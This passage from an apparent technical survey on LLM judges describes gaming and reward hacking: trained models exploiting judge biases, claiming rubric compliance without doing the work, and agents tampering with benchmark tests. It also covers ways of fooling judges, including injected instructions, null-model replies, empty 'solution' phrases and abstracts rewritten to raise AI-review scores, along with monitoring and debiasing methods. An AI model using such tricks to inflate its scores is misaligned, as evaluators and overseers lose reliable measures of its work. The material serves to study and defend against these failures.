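|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |

In Vo and colleagues' table, the injections raised Qwen's false positive rate by at least five points in every language, and Russian worked better than English. A filter that looks only for suspicious English phrases would therefore leave Qwen open to injections in other languages. Against GPT-OSS, English was by far the most effective language. That model's rate stayed the same with Thai and fell slightly with Swahili and Irish, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the injections raised false positives in every language.

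Inserting the search query without any instruction also raised the rates, to between 25% and 31% for GPT-OSS and between 30% and 38% for Qwen. This is keyword stuffing, an old technique for web pages, applied to a judge. It is harder to classify as an attack because relevant passages often repeat the words of the query.

### Judge prompts in agent benchmarks

In benchmarks for AI agents, injected text can also reach the judge through the agent's output, which may go straight into the judge's prompt. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight popular agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program scored about 100% on six of them without solving any tasks.

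The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May and extended the audit to ten benchmarks. It lists eight classes of flaw, one of which is a judge prompt that includes the agent's output without safeguards against injected instructions. The audit found 219 flaws across these classes and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

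Those scores came mainly from exploits other than injected instructions. The most damaging flaws let an agent tamper with the tests, copy leaked answers or run its own code inside the grading program. The Berkeley team placed judge injection at the milder end of its severity scale. That rating may not apply to benchmarks that depend on a judge, since most of the ten benchmarks grade with test suites or scripts, and the paper lists an LLM judge as part of the grading only for WebArena.

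The paper's checklist for benchmark designers includes questions about the judge and recommends attacking the whole benchmark before release. A simple attack is to submit an agent that does none of the work and only writes instructions to the judge. If it scores higher than an agent that submits nothing, the difference comes from the injected text.

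## Testing the judge against answers optimised for its score

An LLM judge that is right about nearly all ordinary answers can still be wrong about many of the answers it scores highest. The tests so far used fixed edits. In optimisation, a person, a program or a training run produces many answers and keeps those with the best scores, which can expose errors too rare to appear in an ordinary check.

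### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers. If someone submits 100 bad answers and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The same effect inflates attack success rates in safety testing, as explained in the section on where judges and raters disagree.

A judge may accept one kind of bad answer almost every time and reject all the others. A model that never writes that kind of answer could then try thousands of times without a false positive, while a model that often writes it would get one within a few tries.

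When some of the answers are good, the outcome depends on how many. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses this case. Let *p* be the share of answers that are good, α the share of bad answers the judge accepts and β the share of good answers it rejects. The probability that an accepted answer is good is then:

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If half the answers are good, 98% of those it accepts are good. If only one in a hundred is good, that figure drops to 31%, and making more attempts doesn't raise it. With 100 attempts instead of one, the chance that the judge accepts something rises from 3% to 95%, but an accepted answer is still wrong 69% of the time. Rejecting good answers does less damage. If the judge never accepted a bad answer, rejecting half of the good ones would only make the search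 take about twice as long.

Selection goes wrong more often on hard questions. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked answers to maths problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. When the model needed two attempts to get an answer accepted, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. This rose to 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two LLM judges also rechecked the answers and found far fewer errors, marking 24% and 13% as wrong in the hardest group, so a second judge may underestimate the error rate.

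Choosing the highest-scoring answer can still work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges picked the best of several answers from the same model. The gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a decline. However, the model that graded the chosen answers, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model from the same family as one of the two judges, so some of the gain may come from errors the two models share.

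Ordinary agreement statistics are a poor guide to how well a judge will pick the best answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge choose among four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Giving low scores to all the answers to a hard question can raise the correlation without helping to choose between them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, switching from pointwise to pairwise judging raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

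*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking a verified result out of a group with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed result at a time. Some of that drop is expected. If a judge is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would rank the good result above all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time. Tests of how well a judge selects the best result should therefore use as many candidates as it will face in practice.

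### Answers with no content

A good first test is to submit answers that contain nothing of value. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) tested three popular benchmarks with a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question. All three benchmarks used a GPT-4 model from 2023 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
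|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Fixed replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge evaluated a made-up comparison instead of the real one. This makes it similar to the injected instructions in the previous section. The researchers wrote it without seeing the benchmarks' questions.

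AlpacaEval had already adjusted its scores for length to stop models from winning with long answers. This helped the null model, whose reply was short. Without the adjustment, its win rate was 76.9%, almost ten points lower. Other benchmarks had added controls for style, but these don't address this kind of attack either. A benchmark can easily detect one reply repeated 805 times, but Zheng, Pang and colleagues warned that someone determined to cheat could write less obvious replies. The Berkeley audit described earlier found that some judge prompts still lacked safeguards in 2026.

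A judge can accept an answer that contains no solution, even when given the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, first noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

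The researchers then tried ten such replies on questions from five data sets. Each consisted of a blank space, a punctuation mark, or a word or phrase that introduces a solution. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers:

| Judge | Kappa with humans | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 67% | 91% |
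| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 13% | 31% |

Qwen2.5-72B had almost the same kappa as GPT-4o but accepted more than four times as many empty replies. The kappa check couldn't reveal this because it used ordinary attempts to answer the questions. Asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. This lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

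These models date from 2024, and some newer judges do much better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on 14 kinds of worthless reply. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially just one kind, and xVerify, a small specialised judge, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. But another specialised judge accepted a single bracket as the correct answer to 63% of maths problems. The test is easy to run, and any false positive on an empty reply is a reason to examine the judge before using it.

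### Rewriting a paper's abstract

Most people who want a better score have real work to submit and can only change how they present it. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* tested how much this can raise the scores of scientific papers. The researchers changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. They used an automated search that tried many versions and kept those that scored best. The abstracts were rewritten in three ways, by rewording them without changing the meaning, writing new ones from a summary, or exaggerating the paper's claims.

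The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected. A rewrite counted as successful if it raised the average of eight AI reviews by a statistically significant amount. About 38% succeeded when only the best of the three styles was counted for each paper. Successful rewrites raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Preparing an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1.

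The 1.31 points describe only the papers for which the attack worked, so an author could expect much less on average. The 38% is also inflated because it counts any paper that passed at least one of three tests, one for each style. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, up to 14% of papers could pass at least one even if rewriting did nothing. The remaining effect is still large. The attack worked less often on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the most effective style succeeded on 20% with Gemini and on 5% with GPT, which is one paper and no more than chance alone would produce.

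The detailed scores are the best evidence that the LLM reviewers were misjudging the papers. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, even though the experiments were the same. The rewritten abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals. The study's argument holds only if experts would rate both versions about equally. That seems plausible for rewrites that keep the meaning, but an exaggerated abstract might impress human reviewers too.

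A longer search can raise the score further. For one paper that the normal search had not improved significantly, a search with about 17 times the budget added roughly a point to an earlier gain of half a point. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 papers without such a search and still found an average gain of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompts and models. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study of more than 500 preprints in which changes to presentation alone also raised AI review scores.

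AI reviewers can also barely lower their scores when a paper gets worse. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers. The reviewers often quoted the errors in their comments but lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the researchers removed the experiments and every table, Claude Opus took off about 6 points and Claude Haiku none. A writing program that keeps any revision with a higher score would be more likely to keep a polished abstract than a corrected number.

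### Why training finds the judge's bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge's score that comes from features such as length or self-praise, and noise is random variation between verdicts. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

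In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above average. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 6.5 and 6, but the second contains self-praise and the judge's bias adds a point for it. The second response then scores higher, 7 to 6.5, so training makes self-praise more common, along with whatever made that response worse.

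Noise in the judge's scores matters most when someone chooses a single winner. If 100 answers are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, because a model can't learn to cause them. But a bias towards a feature raises the score every time that feature appears, and the model can learn to include it.

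Early in training, quality often rises with the score because better answers score higher. Later, when real improvements are harder to find, exploiting a bias in the judge may be the easiest way to raise the score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites earlier work on reward models in which true quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

Nobody can see the three terms separately in an ordinary training run, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions. A judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added half a point if the response had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, good wishes to the user, self-praise and a fixed format. They used the first judge's score, without the bonus, as a proxy for true quality.

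Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's responses for training to find it. The models trained on health questions had these scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
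| Bonus for good wishes | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Adding a bonus for particular words or good wishes removed most of the benefit of ordinary training, and a bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. Evaluation with an LLM judge may not reveal such a decline. After instruction training with the self-praise bonus, the model's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

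### Which weakness a model exploits first

Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in these runs. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, because training then reinforced the feature along with the good content. Good wishes appeared about as often in good health answers as in bad ones, and hacking began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and hacking began after more than 450 steps. This pattern is plausible but tentative, because there were only six runs.

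Lyu and colleagues found a more precise way to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply how often the model uses a trick before training by how often the judge falsely accepts it, and call the product exposure.

Suppose the model writes 256 responses per training step. One type of worthless reply makes up 0.1% of them, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 0.2 rewards per step. Another type makes up 3%, and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. The model should learn to exploit the second type first, although the judge is much better at catching it.

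The researchers tested this by training a small Qwen model on maths problems in 36 main runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of them, and in all 12 the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of the 12. In six further runs, they paired tricks so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower false positive rate or a lower frequency, and the trick with higher exposure took over every time.

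A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would exploit it during training. One specialised judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But on hard problems, the model in training exploited the specialised judge in all three runs and the base model in only one. The specialised judge accepted the worthless replies far more often.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Training compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a reward counts for more when few of the others earn one. With eight responses, the researchers' formula gives a reward a weight of 2.5 if only one response earns it and 0.5 if six do. On a hard problem, the only response that earns a reward may be one that uses a trick.

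The experiment made exploitation much more likely. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses were worthless, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to write such replies, which made up about a quarter of the teaching examples in most runs. Without this teaching, no trick took over within 300 training steps. The results are good evidence about which trick takes over, but they don't show how often a normal training run will go wrong.

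### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, but they give the model being trained many separate judgments to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

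The training was repeated with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92% of each. The panel also scored responses during training, but its scores were never used as the reward.

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. To see what the model was learning, the researchers checked it every 25 steps and looked at the criteria it had just started to satisfy according to the training judge. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

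| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more false credits, since the share also rises when real improvements become rarer. But the HealthBench scores confirm that something went wrong with the weak judge. The model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score with the stronger judge was still rising at the end.

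The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response covered only some, such as a drug's dose without the required daily limit. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a statement too loosely related to the criterion, such as a general mention of side effects where a particular one was required. These proportions hardly changed during training, so a team can look for these mistakes in a sample of verdicts before training starts.

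A model can also learn to assert that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for training on rubric scores. In one, the model imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the other, the model wrote its own responses while the larger model guided its choice of each word.

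After 600 steps of training on science questions, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. One flagged response described the required derivation without giving it, stated that it was complete and met the rubric, and received a perfect score. The second model's response to the same question gave formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an added instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. With the added instruction, the judge could evidently notice the missing content. The researchers regraded too few of the second model's responses to show whether the instruction is also too harsh on honest answers.

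### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers, because no rubric lists everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in the medical run with the stronger training judge. They had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

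Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The average changes after training were:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that required the response to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao,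 2026) describes this sort of exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric.

The 78.4% isn't proof that people would prefer the original model. The panel had matched human graders fairly well on single criteria, but its overall preferences are still those of LLM judges, which can be biased against padding, as the section on surface features showed. A doctor might accept a longer answer that covers more, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to justify.

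Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

HealthBench had exposed the weak judge, but it didn't reveal this problem. The model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of the medical run with the stronger judge, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and about 76% of its weight rewards responses for including something. A held-out test won't detect a decline in qualities that neither it nor the reward measures.

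Rubric training can still produce answers that people prefer, as it did in the study of research plans described earlier. To find out whether it has, someone must judge whole answers without the rubric.

### Monitoring a training run

Before training, the team should submit empty and irrelevant answers to the judge and check a few hundred of the starting model's responses for known tricks. Multiplying the two rates, as Lyu and colleagues did, gives an idea of which weakness to watch most closely. During training, these checks cover most of the failures above:

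1. At regular intervals, have the model answer a fixed set of prompts that it doesn't train on. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts every 25 steps.
2. Score the answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, which must never supply the reward.
3. Have the stronger judge compare the answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric.
4. Plot the length of the answers next to both judges' scores.
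5. Have people read a sample of answers from early and late in training, without knowing which are which.

Either a drop or a rise in answer length can be a sign of trouble. Length dropped suddenly in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed, and it grew steadily alongside the false claims in the medical run. But answers can also get longer because the model is explaining more, and reward hacking can occur without longer answers. A change in length is therefore a reason to read the answers rather than to stop the run.

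The people doing the spot checks should read some of the highest-scoring answers, where hacking is most likely, and some chosen at random to see how common it is. If they read 50 random answers and find no hacking, the true rate could still be about 6%. They should also read answers on which the two judges disagree. They should compare early and late answers side by side, because a stock phrase may look harmless until it appears in most answers. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, automated monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared responses from different stages found it in all six and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average.

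Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, although 100 steps is a wide margin when quality peaks at step 200. The gap also can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

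Suppose a run produces these results:

| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 300 words |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 340 words |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 410 words |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 560 words |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 750 words |

The gap between the judges at step 100 isn't alarming, because both scores are rising and a stronger judge may be stricter. At step 300, the held-out score has stopped improving while the training score and answer length keep rising, so the team should pause and have people read the answers. By step 400, the held-out score has clearly fallen. Unless the readers disagree with the held-out judge, the team should go back to the version from step 200 and fix the training judge or the rubric before continuing.

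A team shouldn't stop because of one small drop, which may be noise. It can set a rule in advance, such as pausing when the held-out score hasn't improved for three checks in a row. It should pause at once if people find that a trick has become common, whatever the scores are.

Choosing the best version by its held-out score makes that score slightly too high, so the final check needs new prompts and new human labels. Any adjustment of the judge needs the same check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of examples, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

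## Making the judge harder to fool

Most remedies correct only one of a judge's faults, and a few make another worse, so anyone who applies one should repeat all the earlier tests afterwards. The easiest remedies change only the prompt, while the most demanding require adding models, collecting thousands of human labels or retraining the judge.

### Naming the bias in the prompt

Warning a judge about a known bias takes only a few extra words in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings against seven biases, with 500 items for each. In the authority bias test, the wrong answer had invented citations and scholarly language, while the right answer was plain. With an ordinary prompt, the open model Gemma 4 26B A4B chose the right answer 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Describing the bias in the prompt raised its accuracy to 74.8%,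 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.8% to 90.6%.

The warning helped less with the other six biases, where no gain was larger than 5.6 points. Across three models and seven biases, it improved 13 of the 21 results and worsened seven. Results for formatting got slightly worse with all three models.

The test also can't show whether the warning makes a judge too suspicious, because only the wrong answers had citations. Before relying on a warning, a team should also try it on correct answers that cite real sources.

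### Judging in both orders

Showing each pair of responses in a random order stops position bias from favouring one system in a ranking without requiring extra judgments, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Judging every pair in both orders requires twice as many judgments and shows which verdicts depend on the order.

The effect of judging each pair in both orders depends on how contradictory verdicts are scored. Soumik counted them as ties. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the sampled pairs ties, this raised agreement for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar it lowered agreement for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Every LLMBar pair has one better response, so a tie is always wrong, even when the judge chose correctly in one of the two orders.

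Averaging the judge's probabilities avoids this problem. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65 and A still wins. In Subramanian's tests, averaging raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, a small decision model, by 1.8 to 5.5 points on four benchmarks, including LLMBar. Asking the question in three different wordings as well, for six calls in total, did not consistently improve accuracy further.

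Averaging verdicts over both orders of the responses helps less with a strong judge, whose verdicts rarely depend on the order. It also doesn't correct other biases, because a judge that favors lists will favor them in either position.

### Having the judge criticise its own verdict

Yin and colleagues also had each judge check its own verdict for signs of a named bias and then decide again. This improved 20 of the 21 results. The largest gain was Gemma's on padded answers, from 76.4% to 91.6%. The extra passes at least double the cost. Telling Opus that the verdict came from another model changed the results by at most 0.8 points, so the judges did not seem to be biased toward their own verdicts.

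Self-criticism corrected 28 of the 106 items that Opus originally got wrong, compared with 62 for a warning against fake citations. In its critiques, Opus typically labelled the citation invented and the claim false, but still reported no bias because the answer was relevant to the question.

The critique works better when the prompt describes the biases to look for. Opus's accuracy on padded answers rose from 94.0% to 94.8% when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", and to 98.6% when it named the bias. A prompt that described all seven biases, without identifying which one applied, raised it to 97.8%. That prompt is probably the best choice for a team that doesn't know which biases its judge has.

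A specialised critic did worse. Yin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the biases. On the three biases it hadn't been trained on, its advice lowered five of nine results. It also reduced the share of Gemma's verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 83.7% to 60.4%, even though the critic had been trained to detect position bias.

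### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik ran nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The main results cover the plain prompt, order swapping, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of the last three. The table gives agreement with human labels in per cent:

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
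|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

The combination did well on MT-Bench, but only the gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Llama, it raised agreement by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 13 on LLMBar. Reasoning alone is a safer default because it needs only one call and never lowered agreement on either benchmark.

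Flash and Claude seem to have done about equally well with the combined strategy, and Flash cost about a fifteenth as much. Soumik's headline result is that Flash beat Claude, but the difference was 1.5 points and each figure has a margin of error of about five.

Higher agreement did not mean less bias, so a team that looked only at agreement would miss the bias that remained. In Soumik's study, the score for markdown preference barely changed for Gemini Pro under the combined strategy (0.76 to 0.74) and rose for Claude (0.68 to 0.73). Four of the five judges also became more favourable to longer answers.

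### Reference answers

A reference answer helps most when a response can be checked against it. The judge then checks whether the final answer matches instead of deciding which response is better, so style has less influence. In Subramanian's tests on RM-Bench, Kev-4B without a reference was 26.0 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. With a reference, it was 1.9 points more accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate. For Jev, a reference reduced the penalty from 12.9 points to 0.1. References also produced the large gains on JudgeBench described in the first section.

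The cost of using a reference depends on how many responses share it. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 wrote a reference for each pair and Kev-4B compared the answers, which cost $4.47 per thousand verdicts. That is not much less than the $6.76 it cost to have GPT-5.6 judge the pairs with reasoning. With sixteen responses to each question, Jev with a reference cost half a cent per question, while GPT-5.6 cost eight cents. On questions with a single right answer, Jev's top choice was correct 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.6's was correct 91.2% of the time.

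A reference answer can make a judge less accurate when a task has many good answers. RewardBench 2 contains many such tasks, and eleven of the fourteen decision models did worse on it with a reference than with a checklist. On its tests of precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

If the reference is wrong, the judge rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones that contain the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the references will score 100%. References written by one model can therefore favour related models. Adding judges doesn't help if they all use the same reference. If the judge's scores are used to train a model, the error would teach it a wrong answer.

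If the judge writes its own reference answers, it will grade other answers against its own mistakes, so people should check a sample of the references, starting with questions on which several unrelated models agree with each other but not with the reference. A correct reference isn't enough to keep a judge from being fooled, since some of the judges that accepted empty replies in earlier tests had one.

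### Statistical correction

A statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction fits this equation to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · d)

σ again gives a probability, and θ is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the weight given to length. The tanh function limits the influence of extreme length differences. The last term adjusts for the difficulty *d* of each question, with weight ψ.

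After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted wins over all questions. This estimates how often the model would win if both answers were always equally long. Suppose θ is 0.2, the length term is 0.4 and the question term is zero. The judge then picks the model's answer 65% of the time, since σ(0.6) = 0.65. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

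Correcting for answer length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. When one GPT-4 model was asked for shorter or longer answers, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The method is almost free and needs no human labels, but it can remove credit that a longer answer deserved, and it corrects only for length.

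HUB-J, the audit framework described earlier, applies a statistical correction for the biases it detects. This corrected about 32% of the shifts those biases caused.

Human labels allow a broader correction. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, Stradiotti and colleagues (2026) give a program the judge's confidence in each verdict and a numerical summary of how the two responses differ. The program looks for groups of pairs on which the judge's confidence is regularly higher or lower than its rate of agreement with people. If the judge is 80% confident when it picks a much longer response, but people agree with only 65% of those picks, the program lowers the judge's confidence to 65%.

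Across five data sets, the method cut position bias by a median of 64%, length bias by 60% and model-family bias by 46%. The best of the other methods cut them by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. Telling the program which biases to look for reduced the remaining length error by an average of 32%.

However, the method needs a lot of labels. Its gains were largest on data sets with more than 50,000 comparisons. On MT-Bench, which has 709, it was only as accurate as the best alternative. It also treats human choices as correct, so it preserves any bias that raters share with the judge. Correcting only a final average takes far fewer labels, as the next section explains.

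### Panels and second-model auditors

Having a panel of judges vote on each item helps only if the judges make different mistakes. As with human raters, if three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistake on 15% of items and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 84% of the time, and the panel still costs three times as much as one judge.

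In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. But voting can't correct errors that the judges share, and the safety audits are less encouraging. The combined evaluators in the *AI Security Leaderboard* still missed many successful attacks, and similar replies seemed to confuse all the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

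A panel's disagreements can be more useful than its votes because they can show people which replies to check. In Wan and colleagues' audit, people could have found most of the harmful replies by reading only the replies on which the evaluators disagreed, about 10% of the total.

A second model can also audit the judge's reasoning before giving the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this mostly on multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue. The cue claimed that a majority or an expert favoured a wrong answer, added a distracting remark, or stated the user's own opinion. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and a model from another family then read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

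| Auditor | Majority | Expert | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

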